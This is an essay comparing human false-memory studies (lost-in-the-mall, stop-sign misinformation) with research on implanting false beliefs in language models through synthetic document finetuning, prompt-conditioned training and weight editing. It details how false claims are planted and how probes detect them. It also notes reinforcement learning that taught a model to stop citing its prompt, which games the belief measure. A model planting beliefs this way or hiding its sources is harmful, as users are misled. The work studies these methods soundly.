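By the early 1990s, psychologists had often demonstrated the misinformation effect, in which people remember an event less accurately after receiving misleading information about it. In one experiment, people watched a video of a killing and then read an account that called a blue vehicle white. They later tended to say they had seen a white one. In *The Formation of False Memories*, Loftus and Pickrell (1995) asked whether suggestion could also create a memory of a whole event that never happened. The question had become urgent because some therapists were using suggestive techniques,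 which memory researchers worried might produce false memories of abuse.

Their procedure had six steps:

1. Students at the University of Washington recruited 24 pairs of relatives, mostly a parent and child or two siblings. The younger adult in each pair became the subject.
2. The older relative supplied three real events from when the subject was four to six, leaving out family legends and anything traumatic. The relative also described a plausible shopping trip and confirmed that the subject had not got lost in a mall at about five.
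3. The researchers turned the shopping details into a false story. In every version the child got lost for a long time, cried, received help from an elderly woman and rejoined the family. One subject read that she had run ahead in the Bremerton K-Mart to queue for a blueberry ICEE, a frozen drink, and lost her way.
4. The subject received all four stories in a booklet, with the false one always third, and wrote down what they remembered of each. The instructions told anyone who remembered nothing to write "I do not remember this".
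5. One or two weeks later, an interviewer went through the events again, offering fragments of each story as cues and pressing for details in a friendly way. Subjects rated how clear each memory was, and the interviewer encouraged them to try to remember more before the next session.
6. A second interview followed after another week or two. The interviewer then admitted the deception and asked the subject to guess which event was false.

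In the booklet, seven of the 24 subjects remembered the false event fully or partly. One later changed her mind, which left six (25 per cent) who remembered it in both interviews. The false memories were less detailed and less clear than the real ones. These subjects described the false event in about 50 words and a real one in 138. On a ten-point scale, they rated the clarity of the false memory at 2.8 in the first interview and 3.6 in the second, and that of their real memories at 6.3 both times.

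When asked to guess which story was false, 19 of the 24 participants chose correctly, but a correct guess didn't always mean that the memory had gone. One woman worked out by elimination that the mall story was the false one, then added, "I totally remember walking around in those dressing rooms". In an earlier trial, a 14-year-old called Chris added the detail that his rescuer wore a blue flannel shirt and glasses, and had trouble believing that this event was the false one.

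Loftus and Pickrell proposed that a suggestion leaves a memory trace with a tag marking it as a suggestion. They suggested that the tag fades and the rest of the trace becomes linked with memories of real visits to malls and stories about lost children. Their proposal differs slightly from source monitoring, which assumes that memories never had such a tag. Loftus and Pickrell presented their study as an "existence proof" and made no claim about how many people could be misled.

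### How often implantation works

Six people out of 24 is too small a sample to give a reliable percentage. In 2017 Scoboria and colleagues published a mega-analysis, which pooled the individual records from eight studies. *Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 30 per cent of participants in the mega-analysis formed a false memory: 11 per cent a "robust" one, 11 per cent a "full" one and 9 per cent a "partial" one (these add up to 31 because of rounding). A further 23 per cent accepted the false information to some degree. The method also works for events other than getting lost. *False Memory*, a textbook chapter, lists nearly drowning, spilling punch on the bride's parents at a wedding and being attacked by a vicious animal.

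Murphy and colleagues also repeated the original study in Ireland with 123 participants, after publishing their analysis plan. They kept the booklet and the two interviews but moved both online. The interviewer never knew the participant, and the older relative had to say how confident they were that the child had never got lost in a shop. The researchers judged that 35 per cent of participants reported a false memory. According to a poster by Dawson, one of the team, the rate rose with each session, whereas in 1995 the number of people reporting a false memory fell by one.

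Another 63 people, about a third of the total, started the Irish study, but the team excluded them because their relatives said they might once have got lost in a shop. Getting lost is evidently common, so some of the remaining participants' relatives may have forgotten a real incident, a limitation that Dawson acknowledges. Loftus and Pickrell had answered an early version of this point by noting that they asked about one occasion, with a particular place and particular people. That answer is reasonable, but a subject could still have attached a real memory of some other shop to the wrong story.

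### Whether the reports are really memories

Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews object to how researchers count false memories. In most of these studies, the experimenters rather than the participants decide whether a report amounts to a memory, so they may count a belief or a guess as one. The 1995 study is open to this criticism because what it coded as a "partial" memory could include speculation about how and when the event might have happened.

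Murphy and colleagues replied by asking the participants themselves, who reported high rates of both memory and belief for the false event. The team also showed the reports to mock jurors, most of whom thought that the event had happened and that the person was truly remembering it.

In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin then re-examined the Irish transcripts for six details from the false story. The people whom the investigators had credited with a false memory explicitly recalled fewer than two of the six on average. Twenty per cent of those with a "full" memory and 58 per cent of those with a "partial" one did not recall being lost at all. The investigators had also counted many more false memories than the participants reported.

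The reanalysis seriously weakens the evidence from the partial cases. Somebody who remembers a trip to the sweets aisle but not getting lost may be remembering an ordinary shopping trip. Leaving partial memories out of the mega-analysis would lower its false-memory rate from about 30 per cent to about 22. The evidence from the full cases is stronger, since four in five of those people did recall being lost. The jurors' verdict matters for courts, where a convincing false report can do harm, but it is weak evidence of what the participant experienced.

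### What makes a suggestion take hold

Of the factors that affect whether a false memory can be implanted, plausibility has been studied the longest. Pezdek (1997), in *Planting False Childhood Memories*, read 22 Jewish and 29 Catholic school students descriptions of three true events and two false ones, all said to have happened when they were eight. The results of this and a second experiment supported the idea that people are more likely to form a memory of a suggested event the more plausible it is and the more they already know about how such events usually go. Pezdek and Hodge (1999), in *Planting false childhood memories in children*, found the same in children aged five to twelve.

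Plausibility seems to affect belief more than memory. Hart (2006) gave some participants information suggesting that childhood enemas were plausible. This information made them more confident that they had received one but did not increase their memory of it. A description of what the procedure involves reduced reported memory, although it might have been expected to help people picture the event.

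Moldoveanu, Shahvaroughi and colleagues, in *The Effect of Plausibility and Suggested Event Frequency*, recently tested whether it matters how often the event supposedly happened. They began with 855 people, who marked which of 20 childhood events they had experienced. A week later, 103 of them received a list of five events that they had supposedly reported. Four were correct, and the fifth was one they had denied, either losing a toy or nearly drowning in the ocean. The list presented it as a single event or a repeated one. Participants rated their belief and their recollection before and after imagining the event. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, gives the rates of false belief:

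| Suggested event | Happened once | Happened repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a toy | 52% of 25 people | 38.5% of 26 |
| Nearly drowning | 10% of 30 people | 22.7% of 22 |

Plausibility made a clear difference for a single event but no statistically significant difference for a repeated one. The researchers suspect that describing an event as routine makes it feel familiar even when it is unlikely. The groups were small, though, and 22.7 per cent of a group of 22 is only five people. False memories were rarer than false beliefs, at 9 to 16 per cent before the imagination exercise. Some participants may also have actually lost a toy and forgotten about it by the first survey.

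People also treat the absence of a memory as evidence that an event didn't happen. Ghetti and Alexander (2016), in *If it happened I would remember it*, found that older children and adults were more likely to reject a false event if it was striking or supposedly recent. This check doesn't work on a suggested event from age five, because most people expect to have forgotten most of that year.

The evidence that imagining an event produces false beliefs and memories is mixed. PsyBlog's *The Most Shocking Fact About False Memories* (2022) quotes Kimberley Wade, who co-wrote the mega-analysis, naming repeated imagining and looking at photographs among the causes. But Moldoveanu and colleagues found no significant effect of imagination on belief. In *When plausibility manipulations work*, repeatedly imagining a rare event made it seem more likely to have happened to the person, but the researchers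 found no evidence of imagination inflation, the rise in confidence that an imagined event really occurred. A single exercise in an online survey is a much weaker influence than two interviews, a relative's authority and two weeks of trying to remember.

The lost-in-the-mall procedure combines nearly all of these influences. The event is plausible and old enough to have been forgotten, the story includes real shops and relatives, and participants return to it several times. We therefore can't tell from its success rate how much any one influence contributes.

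### Building a false world for a model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wanted to know whether a model merely repeats an implanted claim or treats it as knowledge. They measured belief depth, meaning how far the claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. A deep belief should affect related tasks, survive a challenge and look like ordinary knowledge in the model's internal activity. The team implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. The claims fell into four classes:

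| Class | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing, because its training data end earlier |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts the claim on inspection |
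| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Moving the mouth of the Danube to the Adriatic would probably count as egregious.

For each claim, the team wrote a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. This context serves a similar purpose to the real shops and relatives in a lost-in-the-mall story, since a false event is easier to accept when the details around it fit.

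The researchers then compared three methods. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, and the team used the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, the locate-then-edit method that protects a sample of old facts, they broke the universe context into single-sentence edits. For SDF, a model listed types of document that might mention the claim, planned specific documents, wrote them, then criticised and revised them. The 40,000 documents cost about $80 per claim to produce.

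The researchers trained the model on the synthetic documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a fixed marker at the top of every synthetic document. Without the web pages and the marker, the model brought up the claim where it didn't belong. One version, trained on a false account of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy.

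A language model labelled each answer as fitting the false version of the world or the true one, and the researchers excluded answers labelled ambiguous. Brewin and Andrews criticise nearly the opposite practice, in which a partial report counts as a success. Excluding ambiguous answers also has a drawback, because the score then omits cases where the tested model hedges.

### Using the claim and defending it

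The researchers tested whether a model would use a claim by asking questions that didn't state it. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For this claim, they asked for smart-oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature.

Prompted models and SDF models usually answered in line with the false claim, unless it was egregious. SDF models also did so in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. AlphaEdit often installed one aspect of a claim without the rest, partly because it links a short subject to a short answer and these claims were whole narratives. Giving it more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

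Slocum and colleagues compared 40,000 varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context. Both worked about equally well on direct questions, but the varied documents did much better when the model had to apply the claim. A high score on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that an edit has affected the rest of what a model knows.

Prompted models often gave up the false claim when challenged, while SDF models mostly kept all but the least plausible claims. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

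One claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022. When asked to find the mistake in its earlier answer, a prompted model correctly replied that 59 per cent of voters had rejected the amendment. In the debate, an SDF model defended the claim and attributed the result to high turnout in rural counties. Chris similarly added the flannel shirt to his memory of his rescuer. But a language model can produce plausible detail for almost any premise, so the added detail is weaker evidence of belief than the model's refusal to retract the claim.

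The researchers also checked whether SDF models were only pretending to believe false claims. Unlike the SDF models, models told to pretend that a claim was true did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise their reasoning. Longer reasoning didn't help SDF models reject the claims either. Qwen 3, a 32-billion-weight model, could reason for up to about 1,200 word fragments, but it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. The team suggests that training may not have taught models to question their firm beliefs.

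Some models were inconsistent. One SDF model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage about it. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same inconsistency in another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that this is the central difficulty, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher can check. People whose memories psychologists have altered also give mixed answers. For example, the woman who identified the false story still remembered the dressing rooms.

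### Plausibility in models

These experiments support the expectation that plausible falsehoods are easiest to implant. Wang and colleagues found that scores on their strictest test, in which a model is given both versions of events and must pick the more likely one, fell steadily as claims became less plausible. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by how much probability the unedited model gave to the false answers. On most of their tests, this measure accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in success between claims. The model's own ratings of plausibility predicted success less well.

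Training on more distinct documents can partly make up for a claim's low plausibility. When the researchers kept the amount of training the same but used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000, belief in one egregious claim dropped from 80 to 50 per cent, while belief in the more plausible claims did not drop. Adding documents is closer to repeating a suggestion than to suggesting a repeated event, so this result doesn't confirm the finding of Moldoveanu and colleagues. In both cases, though, plausibility matters less with some form of repetition.

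SDF's success at implanting false claims about events after the model's training cutoff is less impressive than it looks. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and implanted versions in which those events did not occur, and the unedited model often favoured the false version already.

The ease of implanting such claims also resembles Ghetti and Alexander's result. An adult who expects to have forgotten most of being five has little reason to reject a story about that age, and a model has no record that contradicts a claim about an event after its training data. The likeness may be superficial. People seem to use the missing memory as evidence about whether the event happened, whereas a model might accept the claim only because no stored answer competes with it.

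### What probes find inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements about ordinary facts, such as whether a named airline is a company, then applied them to the implanted claims. With both prompting and SDF, the probes usually classed the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompted models gave up many of the same claims under pressure, so passing this test isn't enough to show belief.

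The adversarial probes were a harder test. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true from false, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every topic. Including implanted true claims kept the probe from succeeding just by recognising material from synthetic documents. If SDF had left a common sign of falsehood that a linear classifier could detect, the probe should have found it.

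The probe caught most of the false claims, including the subtle and egregious ones, but it missed every after-cutoff claim and three of the five before-cutoff claims. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probe could also use traces of synthetic training. It then caught more of the before-cutoff claims but still none from after the cutoff.

Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". One such probe they examined relied partly on signs of how normal or surprising a statement was. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have picked up their tone. The probe also relied on signs of hypothetical scenarios, which are harder to dismiss as evidence of disbelief, because a model that treats a claim as hypothetical may not fully accept it. Conversely, a claim that a linear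 probe can't distinguish from real knowledge could still differ from it in some more complicated way.

### Consistency and credibility

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues began with poor documents that contradicted the universe context, mentioned the claim only vaguely or contained blanks such as "[Name Here]". They had a model repair one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents agree with the universe context and state the claim more directly strengthened the trained model's belief considerably, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

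An error in the earlier study by Wang and colleagues supports this. They had reported that revising the documents greatly increased belief, then discovered that the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly.

The researchers also varied how credible the sources looked, but this made no difference. Some documents cited well-known people and institutions, others cited invented ones, and others cited none. The team notes earlier work suggesting that models can learn to favour reliable-looking sources, so this result may not hold in every setting. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

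The credibility of a source affects people's false beliefs under some conditions. Participants who heard that all of the suggested events came from their parents formed more and stronger false beliefs than those who heard that only some did, but this difference disappeared when the experimenters added true events to the list. Slocum and colleagues found no strong response to credibility in models under any of the conditions they tried. The lost-in-the-mall procedure depends on a relative's authority, and SDF apparently doesn't need anything equivalent. The comparison is weaker for consistency, because the human studies use a single coherent story rather than thousands of documents that might disagree.

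### Putting any false claim in the prompt

SDF needs a new round of training for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever false claim they gave it, using a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. They trained the model on documents about many false claims. Each document followed a system prompt that stated the document's claim in a marked field, and the model learned to predict only the document. They tested the model by putting a new claim in the field and having an ordinary conversation with it.

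The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the claim without mentioning the field or the prompt. An answer that includes "according to the provided facts" doesn't count, because the model is treating the claim as an instruction. On simple questions about claims it had not trained on, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training claims and 0.86 with 10,000. Beyond the first 100 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 on average. A separate count of only the answers that never cited the prompt gave about 0.54 with 100 claims and 0.76 with 4,000, so the higher figures may include some answers that cited it.

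The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably helped. On claims from two public datasets, belief without citing the prompt rose from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000. A larger model with 27 billion weights mostly learned to follow the field. It acted on about 90 per cent of the claims, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases.

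When a question required the model to work out a consequence or make an estimate, prompt-conditioned SDF came close to ordinary SDF for most claims. The exception was claims dated after the cutoff, which are the easiest to implant with ordinary SDF. With prompt-conditioned SDF, the model had no other source to which it could attribute its knowledge of these events, so it tended to credit the prompt.

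Belief was also weaker under challenge. The researchers asked about a claim and then told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted it. Afterwards, the untrained model asserted the claim in 0.6 per cent of conversations and the prompt-conditioned model in 47 per cent. On questions that assumed the true fact, ordinary SDF did better for every class of claim.

### When training targets the measure

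Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour. They rewarded the model when it acted as though the claim were true and never named the prompt as its source, including in its written reasoning. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched the rate from ordinary SDF.

Before this stage, a model's failure to mention the prompt was useful evidence of belief, because the model had not been rewarded for leaving it out. Afterwards, a model could score well by learning not to mention the prompt while still treating the claim as an instruction. Similarly, if Loftus and Pickrell had paid subjects to say "I remember" and never mention the booklet, more subjects would have reported a memory, but the number of reports would no longer have shown how many remembered.

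Failed versions of the training show how easily this can happen. An early reward gave some credit for indirect references to the prompt. The share of answers that followed the claim reached 0.95, but on direct questions 78 to 93 per cent of those answers cited the prompt. In another run, the model reached a perfect belief rate but almost stopped writing out its reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge the problem. The rise from 0.09 to 0.86 comes from models without this extra stage.

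They also used a Jacobian lens to measure something the reward had not directly targeted. This tool estimates which words the activity in one of the model's middle layers is pushing the model towards. At each point, they counted how many of the ten strongest candidates were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Just after reading a false claim in the field, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.01 after a true one. The prompt-conditioned model averaged 0.01 for both. An ordinary SDF model averaged 0.01 for the claim it had learned and 0.32 for claims implanted in other models.

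The result is consistent with belief, but training had also weakened the signal more generally. For plainly false statements placed in the system prompt outside the marked field, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to just over 0.3 in the trained ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so an outdated lens does not explain the fall. The count also did not predict which claims the prompt-conditioned model would defend when the researchers pushed back. It was only after reinforcement learning that the model gave up claims with higher counts more often.

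## Tests that set the old answer against the new one

When a person or a model gives a new answer in place of an old one, the old answer may be gone, or it may still be stored but overridden by the new one. A simple test is to offer both answers and ask for a choice, though psychologists have argued since the 1980s about what that choice can show. Researchers now use a similar test on edited language models.

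### The stop sign and the yield sign

For *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (1978), Loftus, Miller and Burns showed 195 students 30 colour slides of a road accident. A red Datsun drives along a side street to a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and the rest saw a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions. Question 17 was whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign" or, in other copies, at the yield sign, so about half the students were asked about the wrong sign. After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, they looked at pairs of slides and picked the one in each pair that they thought they had seen before.

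When the question had named the right sign, 75 per cent of the students chose correctly, but only 41 per cent did when it had named the wrong one, which is worse than guessing. This comparison overstates the harm, because a reminder of the right sign improves memory. In another experiment, with new slides and 80 people, the comparison group read a description that left out the detail being tested, such as skis leaning against a tree. They scored 70.8 per cent, against 55.3 per cent for people whose description had changed the detail, for example by replacing the skis with a shovel. The basic effect has held up in the one repeat of the study listed in *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications. In that repeat, by Wiechert and colleagues in 2025, misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls.

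Loftus and colleagues tested two ordinary explanations for why misled students chose the wrong slide. The first was that students remembered the sign but went along with the questionnaire. After testing 90 more students, the researchers told them that the questionnaire might have mentioned a sign, and asked which sign they had seen and which they had read about. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong slide, only two reported seeing one sign and reading about the other. The second explanation was that students had never noticed the sign. Another 90 people filled in a diagram of the scene straight after the slides, and 45 per cent drew or named the correct sign, so at least that many had noticed it.

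Loftus argued in 1975 that misleading information enters the existing memory and alters it. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar's *The Fate of Memory* (1985) calls this view destructive updating and contrasts it with coexistence, in which the old memory survives but is suppressed. The researchers who ran the 1978 experiments wrote that the issue "cannot be resolved with the present data", although the experiments are often remembered as evidence for destructive updating.

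### How scores can fall with nothing forgotten

In 1985, Michael McCloskey, who later trained the network that lost the sums it had learned, and Maria Zaragoza published a more radical objection. They argued that misinformation need not affect the original memory at all, whereas destructive updating and coexistence both assume that it does.

Suppose people watch a theft in which the thief carries a hammer, and some of them then read that he carried a screwdriver. At the test, 40 per cent of both the misled group and the control group remember the hammer. In the control group, the other 60 per cent guess between hammer and screwdriver and half guess right, so the group scores 40 + 30 = 70 per cent. In the misled group, half of the 60 per cent who don't remember the hammer choose the screwdriver because they read about it. The other half guess, and half of them guess right, so the group scores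 40 + 15 = 55 per cent. The misinformation lowers the score by 15 points without removing anyone's memory of the hammer, because it changes the answers only of people who would otherwise have guessed.

McCloskey and Zaragoza removed the screwdriver from the test and had people choose between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had seen or read about. People who don't remember the hammer now have to guess, even if they had adopted the screwdriver. If the misinformation left memories of the hammer intact, both groups score 70. If it destroyed some of them, the misled group should still do worse.

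| Group | Remember the hammer | Hammer or screwdriver | Hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Misled, no memories lost | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Misled, a quarter of the memories lost | 30% | 47.5% | 65% |

On this modified test, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no effect of misinformation, and they concluded that the original memory was unaltered. They also allowed for people who remember both tools but trust the experimenter's account over their own, and so choose the hammer only when the screwdriver isn't an option.

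The same reasoning accounts for much of the 1978 data. If a fifth of the misled students remembered their sign, just under half of the others adopted the one in the question, and the rest guessed, the group would score about 41 per cent. The follow-up questions do not rule this out. They could identify a student who remembered the stop sign but went along with the questionnaire. However, a student who never noticed the sign and picked up "yield" from the question would sincerely report seeing a yield sign.

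The diagram result fits less well. If 45 per cent of the misled students still remembered the sign when they took the test, and all of them trusted their memory, the group would have scored at least 45 per cent, but it scored 41. But a four-point gap in a group of 100 is too small to be strong evidence, and some of those memories may have faded in the intervening 20 minutes.

McCloskey and Zaragoza's account also suggests another explanation for an effect of timing. In an experiment with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues found that, averaged over delays from 20 minutes to a week, 31.5 per cent chose correctly when a misleading question came just before the test, compared with 46 per cent when it came just after the slides. They argued that a weaker memory trace is easier to alter. But by two days, students who had read nothing about a sign were choosing at random, so a late suggestion reached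 many people with no memory left to alter. If nobody remembered the sign, half adopted the suggestion and the other half guessed, the score would be 25 per cent.

### Blends, bets and a third tool

Loftus and colleagues replied that the modified test was not sensitive enough, and the table above supports them. People who lose the memory still guess correctly half the time, so destroying a quarter of the hammer memories lowers the score by only five points. If each person answered one such question, an experiment would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

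They recommended a betting test, in which people divide 100 points among four tools. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and the others ten each, while someone guessing would give each tool 25. Benzing, a student at the University of Washington, repeated McCloskey and Zaragoza's procedure with this test. Misled people did worse than controls even when the screwdriver was not an option. But the effect was much smaller than on the original test, and the reply concedes that a substantial part of the original effect may come from people who had never stored the detail.

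The reply's other argument concerned blended memories. In one earlier study, people saw a green car drive past an accident and later read that it was blue. When they picked its colour from a wheel of 30 strips, some chose a bluish green. People choosing between a hammer and a wrench can't report a blend like that. Blends are suggestive but not conclusive, since someone who remembers both green and blue could deliberately choose a colour in between. Loftus and colleagues thought this unlikely because people held so firmly to their blended colours.

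Robert Belli tried a different design in 1989, and Tversky and Tuchin used a similar one. They asked a yes-or-no question about each tool separately. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) report that in both studies misleading information made people less likely to say yes to the original tool, the hammer, while people were good at rejecting the new one, the wrench. A person who remembers only the screwdriver will wrongly say no to the hammer and correctly say no to the wrench. A simple bias towards the suggestion should therefore lower accuracy on the hammer about as much as it raises accuracy on the wrench, and a larger loss on the hammer points to some interference with the memory itself. Belli concluded that his participants showed both bias and interference. McCloskey and Zaragoza could still be right, because a person who remembers both tools may reason that the thief carried only one and reject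 the hammer.

Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994) pooled earlier experiments in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* and found that misinformation can lower scores even on the modified test. The studies that found an effect also tended to have higher recognition scores, which makes sense because misinformation can only destroy memories that people would otherwise have kept. If it destroys a quarter of them, and people who forget guess correctly half the time, a group in which 80 per cent would have remembered loses ten points, while a group in which 10 per cent would have remembered loses just over one. Misled people can also match controls for accuracy on the modified test but take longer to answer, a sign of interference that accuracy scores don't capture.

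The dispute ended in a compromise. Some misinformation impairs the original memory, or at least access to it, but the impairment is much smaller than the gap between 75 and 41 per cent.

### Scores with the answer supplied

Editing researchers have also argued about inflated scores, starting with how a test collects a model's answer. A language model writes an answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. Many editing tests use teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training, in which the test replaces each piece the model writes with the correct text before the model writes the next one.

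Suppose the right answer is "John Russell Hind", the astronomer who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, and the model begins with "James". If it continues from there, it gets the name wrong. Under teacher forcing, the test changes "James" to "John", and the model may then supply "Russell" and "Hind" and get two of the three pieces right. Small chances of error also add up. A model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each piece right when the earlier pieces are correct would score 90 per cent on the pieces, but would write the full name only 73 per cent of the time.

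In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), every editing method scored lower when models had to continue from their own words, and the weakest methods' scores fell furthest. Earlier tests had mostly used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words at each step. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) reviewed the original tests of twelve methods and found that only one had been tested on unaided answers. In their own unaided tests, methods that change a model's weights did poorly, and a simple system that looked up stored text and added it to the prompt did better throughout. More recent work has begun to test unaided answers. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as a core measure, because methods that look good under teacher forcing often do much worse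 without it after large changes to the weights.

Dropping teacher forcing corrects the score for producing the new answer. It does not reveal what has become of the old one.

### A model that writes one answer and picks another

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, put the old and new answers side by side. They took 1,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard editing dataset, where the eight-billion-weight Llama 3's recorded answer differed from the correct one. For example, the model had answered "Aubert" when asked who discovered 14 Irene. The edits therefore corrected mistakes, unlike the Danube edit, which replaces a fact with a false answer.

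The team compared AlphaEdit with two other methods. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to find weight changes that install the new answer and preserve earlier edits. UltraEdit is faster and needs neither a training stage nor a marked subject in the question. After the edits, the researchers asked each question both openly and as a multiple-choice question, where the model had to reply with the letter for the old answer or the new one. One version of the multiple-choice question added a third option, "I am uncertain / not sure". The researchers counted a case as surface compliance if the model wrote the new answer when asked openly but did not select it in the multiple-choice question.

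| Share giving the new answer | Open, answer supplied | Open, unaided | Open, graded by another model | Chosen from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit perform almost equally well when the test supplies the answer, but they differ sharply when the model has to choose between the old answer and the new one. Models edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer 46 percentage points more often than the unedited model, compared with eight points for RLEdit and less than four for UltraEdit. In another comparison, Gu and colleagues report that RLEdit and UltraEdit did worse than the unedited model and produced many more "uncertain" answers.

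If the open questions and the choices cover the same 1,000 facts, the two scores imply surface compliance on at least 31 per cent of the facts for RLEdit and at least 21 per cent for UltraEdit. AlphaEdit's two scores are nearly equal and do not by themselves imply any surface compliance.

Gu and colleagues compared how likely the edited model was to write the new answer and the old one after the question. If they used natural logarithms, their average for RLEdit corresponds to a new answer about 3,500 times as likely as the old one, yet the model chose the new answer from a list less than half the time. For UltraEdit, the ratio was about 19. In a second model, Qwen 2.5, UltraEdit left the old answer more likely than the new one. The usual efficacy score, which compares only these two probabilities, would probably count most of RLEdit's edits as successes.

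Gu and colleagues conclude that such edits copy the wanted output without replacing the model's belief. That describes the behaviour fairly, but it assumes the model had a firm belief to replace. To check this, they had the unedited model write passages supporting its answer, put the passages in the prompt and asked again, keeping only questions on which the answer stayed the same. A model that tends to agree with any passage will pass this check easily, and this model tends to agree. Some of the passages were also nonsense, such as the one supporting "Aubert", which described 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years. When the unedited model was given its own answer next to the correct one, it chose the correct one a third of the time. Many of its old answers may therefore have been little better than guesses.

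The format of the choice is another difficulty. An edit makes a model likely to write "John Russell Hind" after a question, but in the choice the model has to answer with the letter B. It could fail because the old answer still dominates, or because the edit works only when the model writes out a name. The researchers found that putting the new answer first or second changed the result by just a few points, but they report this check only for the unedited model.

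### Passages for and against the edit

Gu and colleagues also placed short passages before the choice. Some supported the old answer, some the new one, and some a third answer (for 14 Irene, the German astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding). Others were unrelated to the question.

| Share choosing the new answer | Unedited model | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no passage | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
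| After support for the old answer | 14.0% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| After support for the new answer | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| After an unrelated passage | 17.6% | 69.4% | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| After support for a third answer | 31.5% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 30.1% |

A passage supporting the new answer made the model choose it more often than any edit did. The unedited model chose it 88.5 per cent of the time when given such a passage, while the model edited with AlphaEdit chose it 79.4 per cent of the time without one. A passage supporting the old answer more than cancelled AlphaEdit's gain over the unedited model. Only AlphaEdit remained largely effective when the model was given irrelevant text.

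The collapse to 5.9 per cent is weak evidence for Gu and colleagues' conclusion that the edit is fragile, because the prompt told the model to answer from "the given information" as well as its own knowledge. A model that followed the passage was following its instructions. Loftus's students had the opposite instruction, to pick the slide they had seen, and she still had to check whether they were simply agreeing with the questionnaire. The passages for the third answer are more informative, since that answer was not on the list and the model could not copy it. AlphaEdit's share of new answers still fell by 26 points, and the researchers report a large rise in "uncertain" choices. Contradiction can evidently make a model less likely to choose an edited answer without making it choose a competing answer on the list.

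### Editing the same facts three times

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts in three rounds. The first round changed each answer to the correct one, such as Hind. The second changed it to the false third answer, such as Harding, and the third changed it back to the correct one. In the notation of the list-learning experiments, the sequence is A–B, A–C, A–D, A–C, where B is the model's original answer.

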